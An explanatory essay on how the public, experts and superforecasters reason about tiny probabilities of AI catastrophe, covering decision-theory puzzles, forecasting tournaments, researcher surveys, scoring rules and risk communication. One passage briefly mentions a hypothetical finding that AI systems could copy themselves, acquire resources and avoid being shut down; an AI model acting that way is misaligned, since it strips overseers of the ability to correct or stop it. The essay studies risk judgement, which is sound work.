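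Some of these voters may not have meant that extinction was more likely than not. Voters face no consequences for telling a pollster "likely", and as the extinction survey showed, people's answers can change enormously with the method. Others may have been thinking of the distant future, since the question as reported had no end date. Schubert and colleagues cite two earlier surveys in which most people who expected human extinction thought it would take at least 500 years. A voter who expects AI to end humanity centuries from now can sensibly care more about the price of food.

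Voters may also doubt that politics can help. In the budget experiment, a threat that money can't reduce should get no money, however dangerous it is. A voter could reason the same way about AI if they think that AI companies will ignore any law, or that China will build the same systems anyway. And a voter who sees no difference between the parties on AI can't use the issue to choose between them.

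The Argument's staff suggest that the danger will remain theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Protection against it would then be like flood insurance, which people may want when asked but otherwise never think about. The study by Schubert and colleagues provides some support for this. When they asked 183 Americans directly, the average participant thought reducing extinction risk was somewhat more important to fund than other areas of government, such as education and health care.

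The poll therefore doesn't prove that voters are incoherent, but most of the 27% probably didn't mean their answer literally. If they expected to die because of AI and thought the government could stop it, surely more than 7% of them would have put AI in their top two. A pollster could check by asking the people who say "likely" for a percentage, a date and an estimate of how much the best possible law would reduce the risk. If someone put the risk at 60% within 20 years and thought the law would halve it, that would be hard to reconcile with ranking AI below the price of food.

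### Is it a mistake to ignore a tiny probability?

Many voters who say that a catastrophe is very unlikely also give it no weight, and some philosophers think they may be right to do so. People ignore small risks every day. A "de minimis" risk is one too small to bother with, and *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, by the philosopher Martin Smith, discusses the example of a fatal car accident, which few people consider before driving to the shops.

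The idea of ignoring very unlikely cases goes back to an 18th-century puzzle about gambling. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads. The casino pays $2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 if it comes on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected winnings (half of $2, a quarter of $4, an eighth of $8), and there is no limit to the number of tosses, so the expected winnings are infinite. Yet hardly anyone would pay even $100 to play. In a 1714 letter, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested that very unlikely cases "must be neglected and assumed to be zero".

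The French naturalist Buffon later proposed a cutoff of 1 in 10,000. Mortality tables suggested that a healthy 56-year-old man had about this chance of dying in the next 24 hours, and Buffon observed that such men didn't worry about it. With this cutoff, only the first 13 tosses count, and the casino's game is worth $13.

The philosopher Bradley Monton defends a modern version in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). One case it addresses is "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. However unlikely the stranger is to be telling the truth, a large enough reward would make handing over the wallet the better choice on average. Monton argues that people who reason this way will very probably end up poor for no good reason, so they should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. Monton's own cutoff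 is roughly 1 in 2 quadrillion.

The cutoff would determine whether many people should care about AI catastrophe at all. The 1-in-30-million estimate from the extinction survey is far below Buffon's cutoff, but about 67 million times higher than Monton's. The forum post *Most small probabilities aren’t pascalian* suggests a cautious cutoff of 1 in a million and argues that people who work on a risk of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 are not falling for anything like Pascal's mugging. The philosopher Petra Kosonen also argues that ignoring tiny probabilities does not justify ignoring the risk of extinction, according to *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*.

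The choice also depends on which probability a person compares with the cutoff. Suppose the risk of AI catastrophe is 1 in 100 and a new law would reduce it by a tenth, or 1 in 1,000. If a voter has a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding whether the law passes, that vote has a 1-in-10-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe. With a cutoff of 1 in a million, the voter could ignore the issue. Every other voter could do the same, and then the law would have no supporters, even though it would prevent 8 million expected deaths.

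### The trouble with cutoffs

Whether a risk falls below a cutoff depends on how people divide it up. Suppose the risk of AI catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, made up of 20 scenarios with a probability of 1 in 20,000 each. Someone using Buffon's cutoff would take the total seriously but ignore every scenario. Similarly, a risk of 1 in 2,400 a year is above the cutoff, but the daily risk is far below it.

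Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, offer a way to fix this. A person could group all outcomes at least as bad as a given one, and ignore them only if their combined probability is below the cutoff. The 20 scenarios would then count together, but Beckstead and Thomas argue that this version still has implausible consequences.

Grouping outcomes doesn't help when many separate decisions each create a small risk. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) consider a risk small enough for each local community to ignore but almost certain to kill someone in the country. For example, if a chemical has a 1-in-a-million chance of killing each person exposed to it, a village of 100 people might reasonably ignore it, but if 10 million people are exposed, about ten will die.

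Applying the cutoff to the whole population avoids this mistake, but Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that no real person could do so properly. A regulator would have to add up the risks from this chemical, every other chemical and any that companies might introduce later. A cutoff was attractive mainly because it would save people this kind of work.

Lundgren and Stefánsson also object to ignoring small risks completely. If two paints for a playground are identical except that one carries a slightly higher health risk, and both risks are below the cutoff, someone who ignores them has no reason to choose the safer paint.

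These objections are serious for governments, whose rules affect millions of people over many years, but less so for a person with too much to think about. Ignoring small risks can save time and attention, even if a perfectly rational person wouldn't follow that rule. Buffon's 56-year-old may be right not to worry about dying today, but the same daily risk adds up to about 3.6% over a year, which is a good reason to write a will.

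### The devil's tickets

Always following expected value is also hard to accept. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9%. This seems a good deal, so the person accepts. The devil then offers 100 years with a probability 0.1% lower, and keeps making similar offers. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket that gives 10^50,000 years of happy life with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, and dies that night.

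Every exchange seemed sensible, but together they replaced a guaranteed year of life with almost certain death. Beckstead and Thomas call people who would accept every exchange reckless. They call people who would refuse at some point timid, because those people turn down a vastly larger reward to avoid a tiny drop in its probability. The only other option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. This violates transitivity, the rule that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

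Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory about the value of risky options has one of these three problems. A reckless person would have to give up any certain benefit for a tiny chance of something good enough, as in Pascal's mugging. Timidity has strange consequences too. If good things matter less once there are enough of them, the value of ending poverty on Earth could depend on how many happy people once lived in distant galaxies.

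A similar paradox arises with disasters. It seems sensible to trade the risk of one disaster for the risk of a much less severe one that is very slightly more likely. But a person who keeps making this trade will eventually accept certain harm to avoid an extremely small chance of an enormous disaster.

Since every theory has some implausible consequence, a voter who won't follow expected value to its extremes isn't making a simple mistake. But this is a weak reason to ignore AI catastrophe. The paradox arises only when rewards or losses can keep growing, as they can if we count astronomical numbers of future people. If a voter counts only the 8 billion people alive today, the possible loss is limited, and a 1-in-1,000 risk of everyone dying still means 8 million expected deaths. The case for spending money to reduce that risk is the same as the case for preventing the epidemic.

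### When people can't tell small from tiny

All of these arguments depend on people knowing roughly how small a probability is. Under the precautionary argument that Morris described, people who can't tell 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 100 million should assume the larger probability. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues nearly the opposite, that people sometimes have good reason to treat very small probabilities as zero when the evidence is too poor to support them.

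Expected loss gives an answer between these two. A legislator who considers both figures equally likely to be right should use their average, about 1 in 200,000, which is half the larger figure and 500 times the smaller one. If the legislator gives the larger figure just a 10% chance of being right, the average is about 1 in a million. Using the larger figure would then overstate the risk tenfold, while using the smaller one would understate it by a factor of 100. Rounding to zero would understate it even more.

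Nonexperts have another reason not to round tiny probabilities down. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that for them, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the risk. Ord and colleagues showed with an example that expert error matters most when the stated probability is tiny. But people who give small probabilities may already be exaggerating them, as Pinsent argued.

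Morris cites Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018) in connection with the argument for assuming the larger figure, but that paper is mainly about problems with precautionary rules. Stefánsson starts from the observation that most people accept some extra risk of catastrophe in return for ordinary benefits. They support AI research, for instance, because it could reduce traffic deaths and improve medical diagnosis. To allow such trade-offs, a precautionary rule has to permit either small increases in risk or any risk below some limit. Stefánsson shows that both kinds of rule lead to problems.

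Suppose a regulator ignores any increase in risk smaller than 1 in 10,000. A company releases 20 AI systems one after another, each more useful than the last and each adding 1 in 20,000 to the risk of catastrophe. The regulator would approve every new system as an improvement on the one before. But together the 20 systems add 1 in 1,000 to the risk, so the regulator would prefer the system the company started with to the last one. The regulator's preferences violate transitivity, like those of the person who thinks each of the devil's tickets is better than the one before but the last is worse than the first.

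Suppose the regulator instead permits any risk below 1 in 1,000. If ten companies each create a risk of 1 in 5,000, the regulator would approve each one separately but reject their combined risk of about 1 in 500. Stefánsson's proofs don't require exact probabilities, so a regulator who can only say which of two options is riskier would face the same problems.

Some defenders of precaution would say that no benefit can justify a greater risk of catastrophe. That rule would avoid both problems, but it would also rule out most AI research. A more practical response is to set one limit for the whole industry and divide it among the companies. But then, as with the chemicals, the regulator would need to know how many companies will eventually want a share.

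## Do expertise, numeracy or discussion make people better at this?

A regulator setting a limit on catastrophic risk will probably ask experts how large the risk is. In 2022, two groups with good claims to expertise gave estimates of the risk from AI that differed roughly tenfold, and months of debate hardly narrowed the gap.

These answers come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its survey of the public. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats took part between June and October 2022. They forecast privately, then debated their forecasts in teams, and could win cash prizes for comments their teammates found useful.

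| Median chance of human extinction caused by AI by 2100 | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 6% | 0.5% | 12 |
| After the debate | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |

The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 to 2.6 percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times as high as the superforecasters'. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion might not explain even this change, because growing attention to AI safety could have reassured the experts. Some of the debates were also poor. In one, an expert cited a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence.

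Karger and colleagues write that the lack of agreement would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence by Bayes' rule. It is less puzzling if they mostly looked for evidence that confirmed their views, on questions about a future so distant that they did not risk being embarrassed by a wrong answer. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, which fits this explanation.

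A regulator can't assume that the experts' higher figure comes only from knowing more about AI. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The background material on AI also listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of which were 5%.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a more intensive attempt, which the institute ran in April and May 2023. The project brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. Both groups estimated the chance that, by 2100, humanity would go extinct or enter a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive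 or a tiny world economy.

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said it was because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the disagreement.

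Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was an independent evaluator concluding that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

A coherent person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. The sceptics thought there was about a 1% chance that the evaluator would reach this conclusion, and that it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. To be coherent, they should lower their estimate to about 0.09% after any other result. They could therefore be willing to change their minds and still expect their estimate to change very little by 2030.

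A legislator can use the same rule to question an expert. If the expert says the risk is 1% but expects to say 10% after the next generation of AI systems, whatever those systems are like, the expert should already be saying 10%.

The groups agreed about more than you would expect from their headline numbers. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI systems would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%. So a large part of the disagreement was about when the danger would come.

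Hadshar reports similar agreement in the tournament. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among threats to humanity, both experts and superforecasters gave the largest share to AI. Experts who disagree about a probability may still give a legislator the same advice.

### Who was right about AI progress?

By 2025, the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

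Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. On four measures, superforecasters had given the results that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts an 8.6% chance. On that result alone, someone who had trusted the two groups equally about AI progress should now favour the experts by 79% to 21%.

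But the four results aren't independent, since one mistake about how quickly language models would improve could explain them all. Both groups were also too optimistic about green technology, and their accuracy across all 38 questions was nearly identical. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) found a similarly mixed record in forecasts made in 1988 and 1997. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to national borders.

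Both groups in the tournament did far better than the educated members of the public who answered the same questions. The typical public respondent scored about as well as someone at the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. So expertise or forecasting skill seems to help with ordinary questions. But the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so a voter can't use accuracy about 2025 to decide whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

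Newer forecasts suggest that the risk depends heavily on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe in which AI causes more than 10% of people to die within five years. The median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepted both figures and thought that slow and rapid progress were equally likely and the only possibilities would have to put the overall risk at 6%.

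The public is sometimes less worried than the experts. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

### Experts also react to wording

In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) and randomly gave them different versions of some questions. The versions below are all about human extinction or permanent disempowerment, as are the figures Kauk reported.

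| Cause in the question | Researchers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to this outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet researchers who read about loss of control gave higher answers. The same thing happened in 2022, when the median was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general. The forecasters in Istanbul made the same mistake about Poland, and here too an explicit cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The difference in means is unlikely to be due to chance. The doubling of the median makes the difference look larger than it is, because people favour round numbers and a small shift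 in answers can move the median from 5% to 10%.

Wording had a larger effect on forecasts of AI progress. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. Other researchers were asked about every *occupation* instead, and gave a 50% chance by 2116. A machine that can do every task in a surgeon's job can presumably do the job, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. Grace and colleagues note that the occupation group had first answered questions about particular jobs, which may have made full automation seem harder.

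These effects are tiny compared with the 600,000-fold drop in the public survey. As of September 2024, the institute hadn't tested that survey's second method on experts or superforecasters, and nobody appears to have published such a test since.

In a discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, someone from the institute guessed that the effect would be weaker for tournament participants, because experts already had considered views and superforecasters were used to probabilities. A reader replied that a weaker effect could still be large. In the reader's example, superforecasters' estimates fall by a factor of 1,000 and experts' by a factor of 10,000. That would turn the superforecasters' 0.38% into about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% into about 1 in 330,000, and the disagreement between the groups would almost vanish.

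AI Impacts, which ran the survey of AI researchers, argues in its *FAQ* (2025) that researchers who say 5% don't actually believe the risk is tiny. Someone who believed it was 0.0001% and wanted to give a whole number would say 0% or 1%, not 5%. But the public's median estimate for extinction from any cause was also 5%, and it fell to 1 in 15 million, so people can apparently answer 5% without any settled belief that the risk is that large.

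AI Impacts also points out that researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher estimates than those who hadn't. If careful thought showed the risk to be minuscule, their estimates should have been lower. This is decent evidence, although people who find the risk alarming are more likely to spend time thinking about it. The organisation ran the survey again in 2024 but doesn't appear to have published the results.

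Some experts object to the questions themselves. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich read the 2023 survey and declined to take part because he thought asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity. The results leave out anyone who refused for this reason. However, AI Impacts found a median of 5% even among researchers who had thought little about the subject, so people already worried about AI can't be the only source of that figure.

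Researchers can also misread their own questions. According to *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute asked its expert panel what percentage of panelists in 2030 would say that AI progress had been rapid, but at first reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. These differ because an expert who answers 30% may be certain that most of the panel won't choose "rapid".

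MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least about 85% (1 − 0.9^18). The risks surely overlap, so the experts' answers don't imply 85%, but a researcher could test their coherence by asking for the overall chance and comparing it with their separate estimates.

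### Why accuracy scores say little about rare events

Forecasting tournaments often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, and a 60% forecast scores 0.16.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 1 in 10,000. One forecaster gives the correct figure, 0.01%, and another says 1%, which is 100 times too high.

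| | Forecast of 0.01% | Forecast of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the event doesn't happen | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 |
| Score if the event happens | 0.9998 | 0.9801 |
| Average score over many such events | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

The event almost certainly won't happen, in which case the better forecaster will lead by 0.0001. The gap between the forecasts of 70% and 60% was 0.07, or 700 times as large. The gap on one ordinary question can therefore outweigh hundredfold errors on hundreds of questions about rare events. For comparison, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gave the best AI model they had tested by 2025 a score of 0.101.

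The Brier score also barely penalizes people who round tiny probabilities to zero. On average, the penalty for a wrong forecast is the square of its distance from the true probability. If the true probability is 1 in 10,000, the penalty for saying 0% is 0.00000001, while the penalty for saying 1% is nearly 10,000 times as large. In the tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule of predicting that nothing would change. The rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, none of which happened. A forecaster who ignored every possible disaster would also score well until a disaster happened.

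Another common method, the logarithmic score, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who forecast 0% for an event that then happens. This discourages rounding to zero, but it can't identify who did so until the event happens.

On distant questions, the tournament's organisers rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. This gives participants a reason to think carefully without waiting until 2100 for the answers. But it rewards knowledge of other people's opinions, so if everyone shares a mistake, the person who predicts that mistake best will win.

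*Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes an "end-of-scale effect", in which forecasters' errors near 0 or 1 are mostly towards the middle of the scale. Like the careless answers about Oprea's mirrors, honest mistakes will therefore raise a group's average estimate of a tiny risk.

### Skill with numbers

Numeracy, or skill with numbers, might protect people from some of these mistakes. Many researchers measure it with an 11-question test that Isaac Lipkus and colleagues published in 2001. In one question, people estimate how many times a fair die will come up even in 1,000 rolls. In another, they work out what percentage of tickets win a car if 1 in 1,000 does. When Lisa Schwartz and colleagues asked nearly 300 American women to do the same conversion in 1997, only about a fifth correctly answered 0.1%.

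People who can't convert between percentages and frequencies can't tell when they have accepted a 0.1% risk of some harm but refused a 1-in-1,000 risk of the same harm. But a high score on the 11-question numeracy test doesn't show that someone can reason about tiny probabilities of AI catastrophe, because the smallest probability in the test is 1 in 2,000, which is 500 times as large as one in a million.

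In 2006, Ellen Peters and colleagues tested whether numerate people are less sensitive to how a number is presented. They offered people a prize for drawing a coloured jellybean from one of two bowls. One bowl had 9 coloured beans out of 100, and the other had 1 out of 10, which gave a slightly better chance of winning. About 33% of the less numerate people chose the bowl with 9 coloured beans, compared with 5% of the more numerate. Less numerate people also thought a psychiatric patient was more dangerous when they read that 10 out of 100 similar patients would become violent than when they read "10%". The format made no clear difference to the more numerate.

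In another of these experiments, numerate people made a mistake of their own. Some people rated a bet with a 7-in-36 chance of winning $9 and otherwise no loss, while others rated the same bet with a 5-cent loss if they didn't win. The more numerate people found the worse bet more attractive, probably because comparing $9 with 5 cents made $9 look like a lot. A numerate legislator might similarly do a calculation just because the numbers are there, even if they aren't the ones that matter.

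Numeracy may also help people defend what they already believe. Dan Kahan and colleagues gave 1,111 Americans the results of an invented experiment on a skin cream. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. The cream seems harmful, since 75% of users improved compared with 84% of nonusers, but most people got this wrong because 223 is the largest number. More numerate people were more likely to get it right.

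Other participants saw the same figures presented as the effect of a gun ban on crime. Among the more numerate, people whose politics fitted the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to find it than people whose politics didn't. The gap was 25 points among the less numerate. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people used their skill selectively, checking the arithmetic when the obvious answer went against their politics.

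Later studies cast doubt on the claim that numeracy makes politically motivated reasoning worse. In 2023, Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand found no association between the two in a large, representative American sample. In a Swedish experiment on refugees and crime, Thérèse Lind and colleagues found that people did misread figures to suit their politics, but that more numerate people did so less. The evidence for the bias therefore seems stronger than the evidence that numeracy worsens it.

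This matters for AI because the YouGov polls showed that concern about it is becoming more partisan in the US. If people start to treat the risk as a test of party loyalty, better arithmetic may not make them agree. Two numerate voters can each have coherent probabilities and still start from base rates that match their party's position.

Short training can improve ordinary forecasts. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* describes training materials from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study. The materials took about an hour to read and covered calibration, base rates and updating on new evidence. Researchers from the project found that the training improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. The forecasts were about political events whose outcomes people could check within months, so the gain may not carry over to one-in-a-million risks.

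### Changing minds at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is a rare attempt to measure how a public discussion of AI catastrophe affects nonexperts' views. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin, who wrote the study with Soares, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

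Of about 180 people who attended, 89 answered the survey both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%, while their mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more because people chose from seven ranges, and the middle answer went from "40–60%" to "60–80%". Of the 89, 61% gave the same answer both times.

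| How much people already knew about the topic | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers changed their answers the most, perhaps because they were hearing the arguments for the first time, or because they were more eager to agree with the speaker. The study had no comparison group that attended a different talk, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted. Participants were also asked to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", so their answers aren't forecasts of what will happen.

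The answer options were badly suited to small probabilities. The lowest was "Under 5%", so someone who thought the risk was 4% and someone who thought it was 1 in 30 million had to tick the same box. The midpoints of the seven ranges average exactly 50%, so people ticking boxes at random would have produced a mean close to the one recorded before the talk, though the audience probably didn't answer at random.

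The share of people who were very or completely confident also rose, from 17% to 28%, but greater confidence isn't a sign of better reasoning. Suppose someone raised their estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction from 50% to 70% but still thought that extinction from any cause had a 60% chance. The talk would have changed their mind and made their beliefs less coherent. Kestin and Soares could have tested for this by asking about extinction from any cause, or about two different dates, before and after the event.

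### Juries and citizens' assemblies

Better-controlled studies of discussion have mostly concerned other subjects. In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. James Fishkin and colleagues did this in 2019 with 523 American voters, who met for four days, and a control group of 844 who didn't attend. Supporters of the two parties moved closer together on many of the most divisive proposals. The control group makes it much more likely that the event caused the change, but questions like immigration had no correct answer, so the change can't be judged as a gain or loss in accuracy.

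Christian List and colleagues looked for something closer to coherence in earlier deliberative polls. Suppose citizens rank three policies on AI, from least to most strict: no rules, moderate rules and a ban. If everyone's ranking declines steadily on either side of their favourite, majority votes can't produce a cycle in which each policy loses to another. List and colleagues found that discussion brought groups closer to this pattern, especially on unfamiliar issues. AI policy is unfamiliar to most people, so discussion might help them agree on what they are choosing between, but this finding about group preferences doesn't show that it would improve anyone's probability estimates.

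Discussion can also make a group more extreme. In a study of more than 500 mock juries, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman had people choose an amount of punitive damages individually, then agree on one in groups of six. A jury's award was usually higher than its median member's first choice. In 27% of cases, it was at least as high as the highest amount any of its members had first chosen. A jury considering a dangerous AI system might therefore punish the developer more than most of its members would have alone, even if it heard no new evidence.

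Groups seem to help when a question has a provable answer. In 2010, Gary Charness, Edi Karni and Dan Levin gave people the problem about Linda the bank teller. Far fewer people judged Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller when they could discuss it, particularly in groups of three. Only one member has to notice that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, because the others can see that this is right once they hear it.

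This difference may explain why debate in the tournament left both groups roughly where they started. Nobody can prove that the risk from AI is 3% rather than 0.38%. It is easy to prove, though, that extinction by 2050 can't be more likely than extinction by 2100. One participant later recalled forecasters who had broken this kind of rule by giving an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050. A discussion leader who asked people to compare their own answers could probably fix such mistakes in minutes.

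Groups can also benefit without agreeing. In the tournament, the median of many people's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. This works when people's errors partly cancel out, so members of a citizens' panel should write down their estimates before any discussion. Otherwise one confident speaker could bias everyone's estimates in the same direction.

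### Asking an AI system

Voters can now discuss the risk with a chatbot. In an experiment that Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues published in 2024, 991 people answered six forecasting questions. Those with an advanced AI assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than those with a weaker one that offered no forecasts. An assistant that the researchers had told to be overconfident and ignore base rates also improved accuracy. The assistants may have helped mainly by supplying relevant facts or making people think for longer. None of the questions tested whether people could judge a tiny probability.

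Chatbots can also change firmly held beliefs. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had more than 2,000 Americans talk with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A similar conversation could raise or lower someone's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe, depending on which side the chatbot argued for, and the companies that build chatbots have an interest in what people conclude.

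An assistant that only checked for contradictions would be easier to trust. It could ask a voter for the risk by 2050 and by 2100, from AI and from all causes, as a percentage and as 1 in X, and point out any answers that conflict. The voter would then decide which one to change. If voters instead ask the assistant for a number, many may end up with the 10% that Kauk found language models typically give, and their estimates would agree only because they came from much the same source.

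## Which ways of presenting small risks have been shown to help?

Researchers can check whether a graphic gives people an accurate idea of the risks of drug side effects, industrial accidents or investments, but not of AI catastrophe, because its true risk is unknown. Most of the evidence comes from health. Making Numbers Meaningful, a systematic review by Jessica Ancker, Brian Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, found 316 articles, published up to 2020, that compared at least two ways of telling laypeople the probability of something like a disease or a side effect.

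Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025) write in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review* that "there is no 'best' method of communicating probabilities", only methods that are better for some purposes and worse for others. For instance, patients calculate more accurately with absolute probabilities, but relative differences have more influence on what they intend to do.

*How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reviews 218 findings on whether people could remember, compare and calculate with a probability. It rates most of the evidence weak or insufficient, because few of the studies were similar enough to combine. Part 2 (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) covers how large a risk seems to people, for which the evidence is much better. Making a risk seem larger helps people who underestimate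 it but misleads those who already exaggerate it.

Only three techniques had moderate or strong evidence of changing people's health behaviour or intentions: the 1-in-X format, anecdotes, and describing the same outcome as a gain or a loss. All three seem better suited to persuading people than to informing them. For example, a patient who hears about one person harmed by a drug learns very little about how often the drug harms people.

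### Words and numbers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments, defines its probability terms numerically in a table included in its reports. "Very unlikely" means a probability below 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely", the lowest term, means below 1%.

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave sentences from the reports to people in 24 countries. Some people had the translation table, and others saw the range next to each term, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu (2016) reports that people generally read the terms as much closer to 50% than the panel intended, so they overestimated small probabilities and underestimated large ones. Printing the range next to the term brought people closer to the panel's meaning and helped them tell the terms apart.

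But the improvement was limited. According to Verma, Howgego and Padma, only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the panel's definitions, even with the numbers in front of them. Budescu suggested that some people let their opinions about the climate influence their answers. This could happen with any disputed risk, because someone who rejects a number may report what they believe instead of what they read.

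In an experiment with 1,202 people, Mandel and Irwin (2021, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*) also found that numbers, with or without words, conveyed the intended probability better than words alone on all three measures.

Verbal descriptions seem to work particularly badly when a risk is small. In 2004, Peter Knapp and colleagues asked 120 heart patients in Leeds about the side effects of a drug. One side effect was pancreatitis, which affects about 0.04% of users, or 1 in 2,500. On average, patients who read that it was "rare" put their chance of getting it at 18%, while those who read the number put it at 2.1%, which was far more accurate but still about 50 times too high.

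Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, reviewed ten randomised trials and found that people thought side effects were more likely when the risk was described in words rather than numbers. In *Communicating tailored risk information of cancer treatment side effects*, adding numbers to words made people's estimates lower and more accurate, and the difference was greatest for the least likely side effects.

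A range can also be too wide to distinguish very different risks. "Exceptionally unlikely (less than 1%)" correctly describes both a 1-in-200 risk and a 1-in-30-million risk, which is 150,000 times smaller. For tiny probabilities, a communicator needs to give a specific number or a much narrower range.

### The same denominator

In the 1-in-X format, a larger number means a smaller risk, which makes two risks awkward to compare. In 1999, David Grimes and Gillian Snively asked 633 women which of two risks was greater. 56% answered correctly when the risks were written as "1 in 112" and "1 in 384", compared with 73% when the same risks were written as "8.9 per 1,000" and "2.6 per 1,000".

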